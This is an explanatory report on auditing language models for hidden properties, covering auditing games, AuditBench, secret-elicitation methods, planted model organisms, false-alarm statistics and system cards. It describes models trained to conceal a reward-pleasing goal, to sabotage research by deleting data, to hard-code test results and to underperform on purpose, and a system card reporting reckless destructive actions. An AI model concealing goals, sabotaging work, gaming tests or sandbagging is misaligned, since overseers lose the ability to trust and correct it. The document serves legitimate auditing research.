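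Little of this tracing is possible when the training data are secret. An auditor who has the weights can compute a gradient for any document, including one the model never saw, so a high influence score can't show that the document was in the training data. Without the data, nobody outside the company can count copies of a memo to distinguish repetition from independent evidence, or establish that no file contained a certain accusation. Tracing the effects of reward training also requires the answers the model produced and the scores they received.

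Liu and colleagues note that anyone with a model's full training data could run their tool on it. A developer could therefore search on an auditor's behalf, though the auditor would have to trust that the search was complete. If the auditor has only checkpoints from before and after the bank's finetuning, they may be able to report only that the claim began to affect recommendations during that stage, and that its source is unknown.

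## Testing whether audits find what training put there

An auditor who has read, changed and traced an internal state can still be wrong about it. On an ordinary model, nobody can say how often this happens, because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers therefore play auditing games, in which one team trains a property into a model and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is, using specified tools and within a time limit.

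### Games with human and automated auditors

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They gave a language model the hidden goal of pleasing the model that scored its answers in training, even by exploiting that model's mistakes. They also trained the language model to conceal this goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found it. Some of them looked at which features of a sparse autoencoder were active. Marks and colleagues also introduced the technique of having the model write the user's side of a conversation, where its training to conceal the goal may not apply.

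Four teams are too few to show which technique led to success, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game from scratch any number of times. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first guess, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching its training data were key to finding the goal. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so the figures may be too high.

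A game can also test a real audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

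The agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It correctly marked incriminating transcripts from the other two, but lost that evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote its summary. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so this was close to the easiest case for an audit.

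### Questioning a model or reading its activations

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on models that hid a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. A small language model acted as auditor and had to guess the secret.

The most successful methods used only text. In prefilling, the experimenter writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. Prefilling and having the model write the user's side of the conversation both let the auditor identify the encoded instructions and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, though guessing would get the gender right half the time. No method worked well for finding the hidden word when the prompt asked for it directly.

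Readings from the logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because a model can refuse a direct question without activating its representation of the secret, so these methods have nothing to detect. On ordinary prompts, where the model had to use the secret, the readings raised the auditor's success in most settings. The same readings from the original models barely helped, so the useful information came from the finetuning.

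AuditBench is a much larger comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues mostly studied versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in some models by training on conversations that displayed it, and in others by further training on 40,000 generated documents that described it, a method called synthetic document finetuning. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

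The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and usually had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
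| Chat, plus varied prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus varied samples of the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus varied raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

A helper model wrote the varied prompts in the last three rows. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same tools did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that read or changed a model's activations helped or hurt depending on how the model had been trained. On models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained with synthetic documents and the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training, which explicitly penalised confessions, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

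The investigator was partly at fault. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have learned more from the same readings.

The scoring also favours questioning, because the investigator only has to describe a behaviour, and questioning can make the model display it. Questioning might reveal that the bank's loan model turns down northerners without showing whether the internal state responsible represents district or income. Questioning also sometimes fails. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game by Taylor and colleagues in which access to a model's text alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

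### Whether planted properties are too easy to find

The main objection to auditing games is that a planted property may be easier to find than one a model acquires in ordinary training. Narrow finetuning leaves traces even on unrelated text, so an auditor can often find the planted property by looking for an active concept that nothing in the prompt mentions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, point out that something in the prompt usually causes a natural behaviour, so no concept looks out of place.

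Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem. For an earlier draft, they trained two of their three kinds of model without any unrelated conversations, and methods that read activations did unrealistically well at finding the hidden word. They then added ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related data.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested the objection in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small open models. They adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easily auditors found a quirk would then be unlikely to come from how often the model showed it.

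The differences between training methods were large. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's original training, produced some of the hardest models to read with activation oracles and steering. Models trained only on another quirky model's answers were also hard to read. Oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of cases, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. Retraining with the same data in a different order changed little, at least for the one quirk tested this way.

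There is no simple way to correct for this, because the ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the reading tool and the base model. Even adding unrelated data, which had weakened the traces in earlier work, had inconsistent effects. In eight comparisons using oracles, it made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. The models had only about a billion parameters, but Szablewski and colleagues give good reason not to trust a success rate that comes from only one way of planting quirks.

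Planting a property can also make it harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules, for example about whether to buy a car. The training had made the models worse at conversation and their written reasoning easy to tell from the original model's. Wang, Bau and Wallace repaired much of the damage by retraining the models with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one of two answers. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

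That is a correlation, but it suggests that a reading tool can fail in a game because the model is damaged. Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend checking that a planted behaviour appears only with its trigger, that the model keeps its other abilities, and that its text and activations otherwise look normal. They also suggest moving the weights part of the way back to the original:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained

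Lowering q, which lies between 0 and 1, makes the model more natural but weakens the planted behaviour. They applied their checks to medical models with planted biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. An auditor of the loan model would be looking for something closer to these biases than to a taste for Italian food.

### Scoring explanations by what they predict

Karvonen and colleagues look for odd behaviour in existing models instead of planting it. They score an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model would do if the prompt were changed.

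In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code. The call randomNum(10, 2) returned whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model said 2 to 9. An investigating agent suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" had misled the model, and renamed them "a" and "b". The error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. An explanation that cites the parameter names correctly predicts this change, whatever was happening inside the model.

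Karvonen and colleagues collected many such experiments and turned them into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. A second agent then judged the claims using either the original conversation alone, or the conversation and readings from activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

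None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions. This was true for both of the main models studied and for agents from all three companies tested. The tools' readings usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for only 0.6% of claims.

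These tools had all helped auditors in games with planted properties, so the result strengthens the objection to those games. But it applies narrowly, because the agent could only read activations. Changing them would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Nobody knows how many of the claims even a perfect reader could have judged correctly. All the behaviours also had causes that editing the prompt could reveal, so anyone with access to the model could have tested them without a reading tool.

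Asking the model about itself may not help much either. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models improved substantially. But in their test, a different model trained on the same data did equally well, so the improvement is not evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

### What one flag is worth

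Even an accurate test can be wrong most of the times it reports something. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of cases with the property that it flags. Its specificity, c, is the share of cases without the property that it leaves unflagged. If a fraction π of all cases have the property, the share of flags that are correct is

sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 of the loan model's features, of which 100 respond to the applicant's district. If the test has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it flags 95 of those 100 features and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 95 of the 590 flags, about 16%, are correct.

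| Share of cases with the property | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 60% | 97% |

The last row has the same proportion as the game that Treutlein and colleagues played, where three of the five models were saboteurs. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so its success rates don't show how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model. An investigator could also succeed even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. An investigator that scores well in either game could still raise mostly false alarms when few of the models it audits have the property.

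A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Such a test, with the same accuracy, would flag about 115 of the 590 features again, and 78% of those would be correct. But two tools that read the same activation are likely to share mistakes. For example, both could confuse district with income.

Auditors need to test many harmless models to measure the false-alarm rate. Treutlein and colleagues had two, and an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still get both right a quarter of the time. Auditors would need to test 59 harmless models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

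### An audit in seven steps

For the loan model, a full audit could go as follows.

1. **State the claim.** The auditor writes down that the model uses the applicant's district itself to lower its recommendation, and what result would count against this.
2. **Choose rival readings.** The state might instead represent income, ethnic group or the style of one branch's paperwork. The auditor prepares applications for which these readings predict different results.
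3. **Read.** She looks for the state with a probe or another reading method, and runs the same method on random labels and an untrained copy of the model.
4. **Intervene.** She changes the state while leaving the application alone, and checks whether the recommendation changes more than it does after equally large random changes.
5. **Trace.** She compares checkpoints and, if she can, has the model retrained without the suspected files. Otherwise she reports that the source is unknown.
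6. **Test on held-out cases.** She uses her explanation to predict the recommendations for new applications before seeing them. Someone who has read only the applications and the model's earlier answers makes predictions too, and hers should be better.
7. **Report the error rate.** She or a colleague repeats the procedure on copies of the model with a planted district rule and on copies without one, without knowing which are which, and counts the mistakes.

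The order matters most for the first two steps, because an auditor who chooses the rival readings after seeing the results can nearly always find one that her favoured reading beats. The last step takes the most resources, and Szablewski and colleagues' results imply that the planted copies should come from several training methods. Even then, the error rate strictly applies only to planted rules, so the auditor's report should say how she planted them.

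### What developers report and what outsiders can check

Developers already include evidence from models' internals in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. According to the card, interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware these actions are transgressive while it takes them.

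The internal state could instead represent that somebody is breaking a rule, as it might when the model summarises a report of a burglary, without representing the model's own action as wrong. Comparing the state when the model acts with the state when it reads transcripts of another agent doing the same things would help to distinguish these interpretations. Suppressing the state during a destructive action would test whether it affects what the model does.

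The error rate is harder to determine. Karvonen and colleagues observe that system cards use these tools on questions with no known right answer, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. They add that such findings are mostly hedged in the cards. Treutlein and colleagues measured how well one part of Anthropic's audit works, but that part looked for sabotage in transcripts and did not read activations, so its success can't be credited to the internal evidence.

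Agreement between methods may also be weaker evidence than it appears. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, objects that the evaluating models come largely from the same family as the model they evaluate, so they may share its assumptions. The critique concludes that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but it praises the card's thoroughness and does not conclude that the model is unsafe.

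How much of the seven-step sequence an outside auditor can carry out depends on access.

| Access | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Asking questions, and editing prompts to test predictions |
| Control over where the model begins writing | Prefilled answers, samples of the user's side, continuing raw text |
| Weights | Reading and changing activations |
| An earlier checkpoint | Measuring what a stage of training changed |
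| Training data, and the means to retrain | Tracing a state to its sources |

Many of these experiments use open models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen because anyone can download their weights. Cywiński and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that external auditors of unreleased models generally had access only to inputs and outputs, although some researchers had called for more. Such an auditor can state a claim, choose rivals to it and test predictions, but must trust the developer's account of anything involving activations.

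The most effective tools in AuditBench needed only the access in the second row of the table, so a developer could make outside audits considerably stronger without sharing any weights, by letting auditors write the start of the model's answer or have it continue raw text. To check the internal evidence as well, an outside auditor could ask one team at the company to prepare planted and clean copies of a model. The auditor would keep the list of which is which and score the report a second team produces from the activations.
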